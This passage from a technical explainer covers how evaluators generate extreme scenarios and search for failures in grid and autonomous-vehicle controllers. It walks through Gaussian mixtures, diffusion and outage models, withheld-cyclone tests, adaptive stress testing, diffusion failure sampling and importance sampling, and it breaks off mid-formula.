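A statistical generator can recombine the record into conditions that have not yet occurred, which replaying old weather cannot do. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Scenario Characterization for High Renewable Energy Penetrated Power Systems*, built one from German wind, solar and demand data for 1980 to 2019. They scaled the data to a small grid with 300 megawatts each of wind and solar power and a 200-megawatt conventional generator.

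The method starts with the first hour of the year and fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to the historical values for that hour:

f(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, s₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, s₂²) + …

Here x might be wind output. Each N is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the weights w add up to 1. One curve could describe calm days and another windy days, which a single bell curve would blur together. The method draws a value for one hour from this mixture. For the next hour, it fits a two-dimensional mixture to the pairs of values that the two hours had in each historical year. It then draws a new value given the previous one, so an hour of low wind will probably be followed by another. The draws also favour values likely to lead to an extreme event.

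At regular intervals, the method scores the unfinished scenarios and deletes the least dangerous. It calculates the shortage in each hour as

max(demand − 0.95 × conventional capacity − wind and solar output, 0)

When demand is 260 megawatts and wind and solar supply 50, the small grid is 20 megawatts short. For each hour, the method squares the shortage and multiplies the result by the number of short hours in a window starting with that hour, so long shortages score high. If the window is at least ten hours long, ten consecutive hours at 20 megawatts short score 22,000 in total, while one isolated hour at 60 megawatts short scores 3,600. A similar score covers swings in demand and renewable output that are too fast for the conventional generator to follow. To keep 100 scenarios after monthly screening, the method would start with 1,300 and delete 100 each month.

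Kang and colleagues used the highest-scoring scenarios to decide how much long-term energy storage the grid needed. Adding them raised the planned capacity significantly, but the increase slowed beyond about 15 scenarios. This could mean that 15 are enough, or that the generator keeps producing the same kind of bad year.

Several features of the method give reason to suspect the second explanation. Each mixture is based on about 40 values, one for each historical year. The algorithm, as Kang and colleagues describe it, draws each wind, solar and demand value from the previous value in the same series, so nothing in the sampling makes demand rise when a cold, calm spell cuts wind output. Because each draw depends only on the previous hour, the algorithm may also understate how long such spells last.

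The scores don't depend on how anyone operates the grid, so an evaluator can compare several controllers on the same set of scenarios. But the scores measure only shortages and fast swings. A sunny hour with low demand scores zero for shortage, even though similar conditions preceded the Iberian blackout, so the screening could remove the scenarios in which a voltage controller would fail.

### Asking a neural network for an extreme day

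Neural networks can learn more complicated patterns than a mixture of bell curves. In a generative adversarial network, one network turns random numbers into a synthetic scenario and another estimates whether a scenario is real or synthetic. Training the two against each other improves both. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real scenarios, then generates a new scenario by starting from pure noise. A language model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, and the items can be power output levels instead of words.

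*Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, notes that adversarial networks and similar generators tend to produce typical samples. One remedy is to tell the generator how extreme the sample should be. ExGAN, an adversarial network covered in the survey, scores examples by a measure of extremeness, such as total rainfall, and fits the generalised Pareto distribution to the tail of those scores. A user can then request, say, a one-in-a-thousand event. The fitted distribution determines the total rainfall, and the network generates a realistic pattern with that total. The total is only as reliable as the fitted tail. In the crossing example, the tail fit left the collision probability uncertain by a factor of about 300.

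Other generators take instructions in plain language. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Enabled Frequency-Aware Flow Diffusion Model*, trained one on more than 32,000 daily solar curves and 2,000 daily demand curves. The curves had no captions, so a language model wrote descriptions of them. A second language model converts the user's prompt into numbers, and a relative of the diffusion model uses these to shape noise into a curve. The generator can place a dip in solar output at 13:25 on request. A language model rated the match between prompts and results at 4.80 out of 5 for solar and 4.46 for demand. These scores measure only how well a curve matches its prompt, so they are not evidence that a day generated from an unusual prompt could actually happen.

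In *OutageDiT* (September 2026), Zhu, Qiu and Xie present a model that generates seven days of power outages in an American county, in 15-minute steps. They trained it on records from across the United States because any one region has few severe outages. Its inputs are 14 days of outage history, the calendar, and 84 weather variables that continue through the seven days to be predicted. They tested it on 30 ordinary weeks and 30 weeks from ten severe events in spring 2025. In the severe weeks, its mean squared error on a logarithmic scale was 1.55, while the next best model's was 1.89. That is still a typical error of roughly a factor of 18 in the outage count, compared with a factor of 2.5 in ordinary weeks.

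The model's ranges were also too narrow. Those meant to contain 90% of the true counts contained 84%, and fewer during severe events, which Zhu and colleagues call the model's main limitation. An evaluator who treated the top of the range as a bad case would therefore see worse outcomes more often than expected.

Zhu and colleagues also left Michigan out of the training data and tested the model there. It outperformed the best entries from two forecasting competitions, although its error in the worst hours was only 2.5% lower than the better entry's. It was also given the actual weather for the period it was predicting, while the other entries followed their own competitions' rules. This advantage matters less for generating scenarios, since a planner can supply an imagined storm's weather. A bigger problem for testing a controller is that the outage counts already include the response of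 today's operators and repair crews, and a new controller might change that response.

A study of ice on wind turbines shows most clearly the danger of building too much of the past into a generator. *Physics-Aware LLM-Based Probabilistic Wind Power Scenario Generation under Extreme Icing Conditions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used data from two turbines in North China. The researchers divided power output into 256 levels and trained a network similar to a language model to predict the next level from past output, wind, temperature and the turbine's settings. At each step, the generator discards levels that exceed the turbine's capacity or would change its output too quickly. It broke these limits at a rate of 2.85%, compared with 6.58% for a diffusion model and 7.05% for an adversarial network.

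Capacity is a physical limit, but Wang and colleagues used data from periods without ice to estimate the limits on how fast output can change. If ice made output fall faster than it ever had in normal weather, the scenario generator would treat the fall as an error and avoid producing it. In a separate test on volatile periods, the strictest settings cut violations from 7.0% to 2.4% but reduced the variety of scenarios by 28%. Data from two turbines also can't show how many wind farms would ice up together, which matters more to a grid than the behaviour of any one turbine.

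### Driving scenes that no fleet has recorded

In February 2026 Waymo introduced its World Model, which generates driving scenes as the car's sensors would record them. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to produce interactive three-dimensional scenes. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar output alongside the camera images. The example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a tumbleweed the size of a car, and a flooded street with furniture floating in it.

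Engineers can type a description of a scene, change the time of day or the weather, rearrange the road and traffic signals, or place other road users. They can also give the simulated car a different route from the recorded one. A simulation that only reconstructs recorded views fails when the car moves too far from the original path, because nobody recorded what was visible from there. The World Model generates the missing views. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into camera and lidar scenes. Waymo presents this as its most factual option, although the lidar data is still an estimate.

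Waymo's announcement shows videos and three-dimensional scenes but gives no accuracy figures. It doesn't report how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, or whether the driving software makes the same decisions in a generated scene as in the real one. A lidar mismatch could matter on the flooded street, where still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor and leave a gap in the data. If the generated data showed a solid surface there, the software would be tested on different data from what it would receive on the road.

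Waymo could measure the accuracy of generated lidar data on scenes it has already recorded by generating the data from the camera images alone and comparing them with the recorded lidar data. For scenes with no recording, such as one with an elephant, it would have to assume that the generated data would be equally accurate.

### Withholding the worst events

An evaluator can hide part of the record to test whether a generator can go beyond its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They created one by removing every strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 and above, from weather data for 1979 to 2015, then tested the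 network on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

Removing the strong cyclones cut the training data by a quarter, which alone might have weakened the network. So Sun and colleagues trained a comparison version with a quarter of the data removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. Another version lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific, another lacked them only in the North Atlantic, and a fifth had the full data. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, for 25 networks in all.

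The networks with strong cyclones in their training data forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed, predicting that weaker storms would stop growing near the strongest level in the training data and that storms already above that level would weaken. None of their forecasts reached the observed intensity, so a grid operator using such a network would have prepared for a moderate hurricane.

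All these versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather and weak cyclones, so ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the failure. A check of physical consistency would not have revealed it either, because the wind and pressure near the centre of a cyclone, which should balance, did so no better in forecasts from the networks trained on the full data.

Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin hurt the forecasts much less. The network trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones forecast that all 13 storms there would intensify, and on 3 of them it did about as well as the network trained on the full data. It had apparently learned from similar storms in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

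Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found the same pattern in a real event. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours, almost twice the area's highest amount in the training data. Two networks, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 millimetres five days ahead. The team then trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which similar storms elsewhere never produced more than 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds correctly. GraphCast had relied on heavy rain in other places and showed no sign that it could extrapolate from lighter rain in Dubai.

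Newer networks are better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three on 178 storms, and the two in operational use outperformed a leading conventional forecast by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network that produces up to 1,000 alternative forecasts, which capture rare events better than the usual 50. But *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports that conventional models still do better on record-breaking events. A good forecast of a strong cyclone doesn't show that a network can extrapolate if its training data contain other cyclones just as strong.

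Evaluators can apply the same check to any generator. They remove the worst known events, along with the hours around them and similar events elsewhere, and retrain the generator from scratch. They also train a comparison version with the same amount of ordinary data removed. If only the comparison version can produce events as bad as the missing ones, the generator has to train on such events before it can produce them. For Texas, this would mean removing the cold spells of 1951, 1983, 1989 and 2021 and checking whether the output includes any that are as cold and as long.

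OutageDiT's test in Michigan was closer to the single-basin experiment, because severe storms from other states remained in the training data. The full check would be very expensive for the World Model, since it would require finding and removing every flood from a huge video collection and retraining Genie. Waymo could apply the check to the lidar training alone by leaving out all recordings made in snow, generating snowy scenes and comparing them with the excluded recordings.

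Failing the check is more informative than passing it, because a generator that produces a frost like that of 2021 without having trained on one might still be unable to produce anything worse. It is also hard to verify how often the generator should produce such frosts. One in 71 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of anywhere from one every 13 years to one every 2,800. Generating 10,000 synthetic years doesn't narrow that range, because they add no evidence about rare frosts beyond the data and physics that went into them.

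### Possible, plausible and correctly weighted scenarios

A scenario is possible if it breaks no physical law, as with an elephant on a city street. If a car's software fails to stop for the elephant, engineers have found a fault, and they may decide to fix it without knowing how often elephants get loose. If the software does stop, they have learned only about that scenario. Scenarios from generators that engineers train to make a controller fail can also reveal faults, but passing one shows only that the controller handles that scenario.

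A plausible scenario must also be internally consistent. For a winter storm, the demand, the wind and the number of frozen plants must all match the same weather. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) produce plausible extremes by altering real hurricanes. They choose an outcome, use a weather model to calculate which changes to the starting conditions would bring the storm closer to it, and make those changes in small steps. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Small changes gave the simulated storm a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and hit the American East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's.

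Plausible scenarios support conditional claims, such as that a controller would keep the grid running through a repeat of December 1989 with today's demand. Planning standards require claims of this kind. But the altered Fiona doesn't show how often such a storm would occur, because the method searched for it deliberately. Lin and Emanuel, climate scientists quoted in *Assessing Catastrophes*, argue that predicting a gray swan is useful in practice only if the prediction includes a probability, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a storm surge will exceed a certain height.

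Estimating a controller's failure probability requires scenarios that either occur as often as they would in operation or carry weights that correct for the difference, as in importance sampling. If a controller fails in 30 of the 100 scenarios that remain after the German screening, its failure probability isn't 30%, because the method favoured dangerous values and then deleted the milder years.

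An evaluator can sometimes estimate how often an extreme event occurs from the weather record and use the generator only for the event's details. Suppose a controller fails in 20 of 100 generated cold spells as bad as February 2021. If such spells come once every 50 years, the controller will fail about once every 250 years. If they come once every 141 years, it will fail about once every 700. The generated spells must still have the right mix of wind, timing and length. If the controller fails only when there is no wind, and the generator makes windless spells twice as common as they really are, the estimated failure rate will be twice the true one.

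## Searching for the scenarios in which a controller fails

An adversarial search chooses scenarios based on how the controller performs, whereas a weather generator produces the same cold spells for every controller. The search runs a scenario, measures how close the controller came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next scenario. An ordinary optimiser or a learned agent can make these choices. In a few hundred runs, a good search can find failures that millions of random draws might miss.

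Suppose the pedestrian in the crossing example always steps out. The car stops 6 metres short on a dry road with a clear view, 3 metres short on ice, and 2 metres short when the parked van hides the pedestrian. A search could change one condition at a time and keep the change that reduces this margin most. It would run the dry, clear case first, then ice alone, then the van alone. It would then keep the van and add ice, and the fourth run would end in a collision. Random draws would need 100 runs on average to produce the collision, or 10,000 if the pedestrian's behaviour were also drawn at random. If each run recorded only whether the car collided, the first three results would be identical, and there would be no basis for choosing which change to keep.

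An evaluator first decides what the search may change. In driving tests this is often the motion of other road users or the errors in the car's sensors, and in simulated power grids it is usually which lines to disconnect. The evaluator also chooses an objective, such as finding the smallest safety margin or the most probable failure, and sets limits that keep the scenarios plausible, such as a cap on how fast a pedestrian can accelerate. The search may stop at the first failure or after a fixed number of runs. These choices limit which failures the search can find, so a search that changes only sensor errors will miss failures that occur only on icy roads.

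### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable scenario that ends in failure. An agent chooses a disturbance at each step of the simulation and learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest total reward. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define the reward case by case. Without one optional term, it is

0, if the run has ended in failure

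−α − βd, if the run has reached its time limit without a failure

log P(a), at every other step

Here a is the disturbance, P(a) is its probability, d is how far the run ended from failure, and α and β are constants that the evaluator sets. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reflects how probable the whole sequence was. The total is −6.9 for ten disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each, and −23 for ten with a probability of 0.1 each. The penalty α is much larger. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) sets it at 10,000. Even a very improbable crash therefore scores better than no crash, and a probable crash scores best.

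In a typical test, a car approaches a crosswalk from 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second while a pedestrian starts to cross. The agent controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The βd term rewards it for bringing the two closer before it has caused any crash. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that without such a hint, the agent may learn to choose only probable disturbances and never find a failure. They removed the hint and used go-explore, an algorithm that saves the states it reaches and starts new attempts from them. It found crashes in scenarios where other learning methods failed.

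Koren and colleagues argue that the probability of the most likely failure scenario is an upper bound on the probability of any other, but it does not bound their total. If the most likely scenario has a probability of one in a billion, a million others almost as likely would bring the total probability of failure to about one in a thousand. The bound also requires accurate models of everyone in the scenario and a search that has found the true maximum. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search may find only a local one.

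The method's results nevertheless became part of the case for certifying ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes applying the method to a prototype. The search found several kinds of near mid-air collision, in which two planes pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and the researchers reported them to the developers.

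### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A search for the single most probable failure has little reason to look for a second kind. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, aim to reproduce the full range of failures, each in proportion to its probability. In symbols, they want to draw disturbances x from

p(x | failure) ∝ 1[x causes a failure] × p(x)

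where p(x) is the assumed distribution of disturbances and the bracket is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise.

The method first draws disturbances at random from p(x) and measures the margin in each run. It then trains a diffusion model on the results to generate disturbances for a requested margin. In each later round, the model generates disturbances for margins between the current threshold and zero, and the simulator runs them. The threshold then drops to the margin that separates the least safe runs, such as the lowest 30%, from the rest. The model trains again on the least safe runs from all rounds so far. The process stops when the threshold reaches zero, meaning that at least that share of the new runs fail.

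To check the results, Delecki and colleagues needed a sample of true failures. One of their test controllers lands a simulated spacecraft and misses the pad about 5.6 times in 10 million landings. Collecting its failures took 2 billion random runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They then measured coverage, the fraction of true failures with at least one generated failure close by.

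Adaptive stress testing made the lander miss in 91% of runs but covered only 3% of the true failures. Diffusion-based sampling made it miss in 67% of runs and covered 88%. An evaluator who looked only at how often each search made the lander miss would have wrongly chosen stress testing. On an automatic system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, stress testing covered 0.2% of the failures and diffusion-based sampling covered 98%.

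### A commercial truck planner

These were simple controllers. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, a July 2026 paper from Stanford University and the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, tests both methods on a commercial truck planner. In its scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At every step, the search shifts where the truck's software perceives that vehicle to be. A failure is a collision between the two.

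A standard driver model collided in 40% of random runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which by the rule of three puts its collision probability in this test below 0.15%. The researchers trained each search for 1,000 runs and then evaluated it on 300 more.

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average log-probability of the sensor errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
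| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Stress testing produced collisions with far less computation, but it relied on much less probable sensor errors. The errors in the collisions found by diffusion were about as probable as those in ordinary random runs. The researchers also describe the diffusion failures as more varied, which fits the lander results, but they report no measure of variety for the truck.

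They counted nine diffusion collisions and ten further near misses. They classed four of the collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared, and attributed the other five to the planner. With so few collisions, the true unavoidable share could be from 14% to 79%. The classification also depends on timing. The braking needed to avoid a vehicle ahead is v²/(2d), where v is the closing speed and d is the gap, so it grows without bound as the gap closes. On average, the required braking passed the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so earlier braking might have prevented some of the crashes classed as unavoidable.

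The probabilities in the table come from an assumed model of sensor errors, because measuring the real errors would have been expensive and the results would have applied to only one set of hardware. In the model, the errors average zero and their spread grows with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. The researchers treat the modelled errors as an upper bound. If a real sensor's errors are no larger, the truck should be at least as safe as it was in the simulation.

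That argument is reasonable for the size of each error, but the model also draws each step's error independently, while real errors can persist. Suppose a sensor places a vehicle at least two standard deviations too far to the left for ten steps in a row. The chance of this is about 4 in 10¹⁷ if the errors are independent, but about 1 in 44 if one misalignment causes all ten. The same issue affects the comparison between the two searches. Taken at face value, the gap between their average log-probabilities makes a typical stress-testing collision roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ times less probable than one from the other search. A constant offset would account for a gap of that kind, because the model penalises it at every step, even though it could be a single fault in a real truck.

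The collisions are still useful for debugging. The researchers used a statistical method to group 300 stress-testing failures into three typical sequences of errors, and reapplying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The sequences also show that the agent added unnecessary errors, such as a rightward error before the leftward one needed to cause the collision. The study didn't examine whether any of these failures would occur on a real truck.

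### Learning from weaker versions

Both of these searches rely on a margin to guide them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) dealt with controllers that only pass or fail. Versions of a learned controller from partway through training fail much more often than the final one, so they used records of those failures to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the final controller on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the controller failed.

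After 300,000 training episodes, a controller trained to keep a simulated human figure standing let it fall about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test as long as the whole training run would have had a 7% chance of producing no falls. With the predictor, the search typically found a fall after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. Finding a fall took 6 minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For a driving controller, the typical number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5.

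The method assumes that weak and strong versions of the controller fail in similar ways. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of scenario x and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ. Failures of the early versions then show which scenarios are difficult, and training lowers the chance of failure by the same factor in every scenario. If the final version has a new kind of failure, however, the predictor has no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the scenarios that had caused failures during training. For one of the five versions of the standing controller they tested, this found no failures, even though that version could still fall.

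*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides a partial check of the assumption by rerunning thousands of scenarios from three controllers' training logs with the final versions of those controllers. Between 2% and 10% of the results changed. Most scenarios were passes both times, so the changes were a larger share of the failures. For a parking controller, the counts imply that about 60% of the logged failures had become passes, and that about 30% of the final version's failures had been passes in the log. For a controller that balances a human figure, both shares were nearly 60%. Some of these changes are due to chance, since the same scenario can end differently when repeated. The difficult kinds of scenario still largely stayed difficult, since a predictor trained on the old logs gave a failing scenario a higher score than a passing one about 80% of the time.

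The predictor in that study is a small world model that serves as a fast simulator. Given a starting configuration, such as the shape of a road, it predicts step by step what the controller will observe and do, when the run will end, and whether it will end in failure. Ten of these models can rank 3,000 configurations in about half a minute, and the real simulator then runs only 50 candidates. In the parking, balancing and road-driving tests, the best combinations found an average of 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best rival predictors, though the difference in the balancing test could be chance. Since the real simulator runs every chosen candidate, an error in the world model can't create a false failure, but the search may miss a real failure if the model scores it too low.

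### Implausible adversaries

Critics of adversarial testing point out that an unrestricted adversary can make almost any controller crash. Testers learn nothing about the software from a crash in which a pedestrian sprints under the wheels. Researchers have responded by penalising implausible behaviour in the search.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, start with a diffusion model that has learned from recorded traffic how groups of vehicles move. As the model turns noise into trajectories, the search pushes a few selected vehicles towards a collision with the test car. Their objective is to minimise

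safety score + λ × D

where the safety score is lower for more dangerous scenes and D measures how far the pushes have moved the traffic model from its original behaviour. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the scenarios that the altered model produces. The constant λ sets the price of being unrealistic.

D is also at least ln(1/p) for any model that produces only failures, where p is the probability of failure in the original traffic. That minimum is 6.9 for one-in-a-thousand failures and 13.8 for one-in-a-million failures. The penalty therefore favours common failures over rare ones, which is sensible for most debugging, but a strict cap on D would exclude the rarest disasters, however realistic they were.

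On recorded city traffic, the search caused collisions in 60% of runs and scored 0.74 for realism (higher is better). An older method caused collisions in 51% of runs and scored 0.61, while another scored 0.80 but caused collisions in only 1%. In a separate test, pushing vehicles only towards a crash gave an 88% collision rate. Also pushing them towards feasible driving lowered the collision rate to 51% and the share of runs in which a vehicle left the road from 1.4% to 0.1%. The realism score compares overall statistics of motion with those in real traffic, so several cars could box in the test car and still score well if each moved normally.

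### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A plausible crash may still not be the controller's fault. Corso and colleagues ran ordinary adaptive stress testing on a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it found, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. In a simpler test with one pedestrian, they changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken safe-driving rules. The search then found more useful failures, including one in which sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

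Another approach is to check whether a reference driver would have crashed in the same encounter. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, blame the controller only if the careful driver modelled in UN Regulation 157 would have avoided the crash. In their search, 88.7% of the crashes met this test, about twice the share for the best rival method. The share was 79.7% and 97.1% with two other reference models, and only 2.2% of the crashes were unavoidable for all three. On roundabouts, the share under the UN model fell to 57.5%, probably because its driver can only brake, which helps less when vehicles approach from the side.

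Simpler definitions of an avoidable crash can be very lenient or very strict. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at any instant, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead of more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres. At 15 metres per second, that distance is 18.8 metres. Almost any crash would count as avoidable if the car began the run on an open road, and the paper calls the measure weak evidence. The braking test in the truck study can be very strict, because it may be applied at a moment when it is already too late to stop.

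A crash should count towards the failure probability even if the controller wasn't to blame, unless the evaluator's definition of failure excludes such crashes. Blame matters when engineers decide what to fix. A crash that is unavoidable once a pedestrian appears from behind a parked van may have been easy to avoid a few seconds earlier, by slowing down beside the van.

### Finding the same failure repeatedly

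Corso and colleagues' 25 failures were also all of one kind. They tried a second change to the reward, a bonus for failures whose trajectories differed from those already found. Of the 25 failures this search found, 15 were still of that kind. In 4 others, a car didn't brake enough for a pedestrian, and in the remaining 6, the second car came too close to the first.

Some searches mostly return failures that are already known. On the road-driving task, Xu and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which makes small changes to known failures and keeps the most promising results. It produced an average of 36.8 failures per 50 runs, but 33 were copies of failures already in the training log. Ranking new random roads instead gave 12.2 new failures of more varied kinds. The world model's accuracy may have made the problem worse by keeping the genetic algorithm close to the crashes that the model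 could predict best.

Measures of variety can also be misleading. *Teach-to-Crash* uses the average distance between pairs of scenarios. Fifty near-copies of one crash and fifty of another can score well if the two crashes are different enough, even though an engineer would learn of only two faults. Counting groups of similar failures avoids this problem, but the count depends on how finely the evaluator divides the failures.

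### When a search finds nothing

A search can miss failures because the evaluator has tuned it badly. The learning rate, for example, controls how much the agent changes after each batch of experience. In the truck study, raising it from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the collision rate in a 300-run trial from 96% to 3%, even though the planner was the same.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a simple driving controller at a crossroads with another car coming from the south, north, west or east. With the car coming from the south, they ran 707 million random simulations and found 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million. The cross-entropy method, a standard search that repeatedly fits a bell curve to the most dangerous samples, ran for about 32 hours and found none. An evaluator with no other evidence might have concluded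 that the controller was safe. A diffusion search found many collisions and covered 80% of the true failures. But it covered only 43% when the car came from the west, so a search that finds many failures can still miss more than half of the range of failures.

Measuring coverage in this way requires a large sample of true failures, which Wang and colleagues needed three weeks on a computer cluster to collect. Nobody could collect such a sample for a controller that fails once in a billion runs. An evaluator can instead try the search on a weakened version of the controller, or plant known faults and see how many the search finds. If it misses planted faults, then its finding no failures in the real controller is weak evidence of safety, and even a search that finds every planted fault may miss faults of a different kind.

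### Success under attack and the failure probability

The diffusion search caused collisions in 21% of its runs with a car from the south, almost 150,000 times the true rate. With a car from the north, where the true rate was 757 per million, it caused collisions in only 0.5% of its runs. Dividing every search result by a standard factor wouldn't correct for this. The controller was more than 500 times as likely to crash with a car from the north, but the search succeeded 44 times as often with a car from the south, so engineers who compared the search's success rates would have focused on the wrong problem.

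The rate also depends on how aggressive the tester makes the adversary. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, give theirs a dial, α, that runs from 0 to π/2. Its reward includes

sin(α) × interference with the test car + cos(α) × its own efficient driving

When the setting is 0, the adversary tries to make good progress, and at π/2 it concentrates on interfering. A developer could report a higher or lower success rate by changing the setting, without changing the controller. Comparing controllers at a fixed setting is fairer, but can still miss differences in how severe the crashes are. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, a partly learned controller crashed in 26% of attacks and a rule-based one in 51%, but the partly learned controller's crashes happened at an average relative speed of 19.7 metres per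 second, compared with 2.1 for the rule-based one.

Fixing the failures that a search finds lowers the search's success rate more than it lowers the risk. After the researchers retrained the rule-based controller on crashes from the search, its failures fell by between 43% and 100% on the scenes used for tuning, but by 30% to 38% on new scenes. Estimating the failure probability requires importance sampling, and an evaluator can calculate the importance weights only if the search draws scenarios from a known distribution.

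## Estimating failure rates with importance sampling

Importance sampling favours dangerous scenarios, as an adversarial search does, but it draws them from a distribution that the evaluator specifies. The evaluator therefore knows how much more often each scenario appears in testing than in real use, and can weight each failure to correct for the difference. With a good choice of distribution, this gives the same estimate as ordinary Monte Carlo testing from a small fraction of the runs.

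### Why ordinary testing takes so many runs

Monte Carlo testing scores each run as 1 if the controller fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the failure probability is p, the score has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np))

For rare failures, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/p runs, enough to expect 100 failures. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the example of a failure probability of one in a billion, which takes 100 billion runs. At one second per run, a single processor would need about 3,200 years.

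### Drawing failures more often and correcting for it

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x under the operating distribution, and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution, from which the evaluator actually draws. As before, f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each run gets a weight,

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

and the estimate of the failure probability is the average of f(x) × w(x) over all n runs. A scenario that the proposal makes 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth of a failure.

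In the crossing example, the pedestrian steps out in 1 approach out of 100, and the parked van and the ice are each present in 1 out of 10. Suppose the proposal raises all three chances to one half. The car then hits the pedestrian in 1 run out of 8, and each collision has a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.1/0.5) × (0.1/0.5), or 0.0008. In 1,000 runs the tester should expect 125 collisions, which gives an estimated collision rate of 125 × 0.0008/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, the correct answer. The relative error is about 8%, and ordinary testing would need 1.4 million runs to match that.

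The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals p. To see why, add up the contributions of all scenarios, each multiplied by its chance of being drawn:

Σ q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) × f(x) = p

The proposal q(x) cancels out of the estimate's expected value only if q(x) is above zero for every failing scenario that can occur in real use. If all the collisions happen on ice, a proposal that never includes ice will miss them and give an estimate of zero.

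The choice of proposal does affect the variance. The ideal one is

q*(x) = f(x) × p(x)/p

which contains only failures, each in its natural proportion. Every run then fails with a weight of exactly p, so a single run gives the right answer with no error. Unfortunately, writing down this distribution requires knowing p, which is what the test is supposed to find, as well as which scenarios fail. At the crossing, the ideal proposal makes the pedestrian, the van and the ice certain, but an evaluator could choose it only after working out that the car fails when they coincide. Practical methods look for something close to it.

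### A disturbance of four standard deviations

Suppose a single disturbance, such as a gust of wind, follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The controller fails if the disturbance is 4 or more, which has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000. By the formula above, ordinary testing needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability with a 10% standard error.

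Now suppose the evaluator draws from a bell curve of the same width centred at 4. About half the runs fail. Dividing one curve by the other gives the weight:

w(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

A failure at 4 counts for about 1/3,000 and a failure at 5 for about 1/160,000, because larger disturbances are much rarer in reality than in the test. The relative error of the estimate is

√((M/p² − 1)/n)

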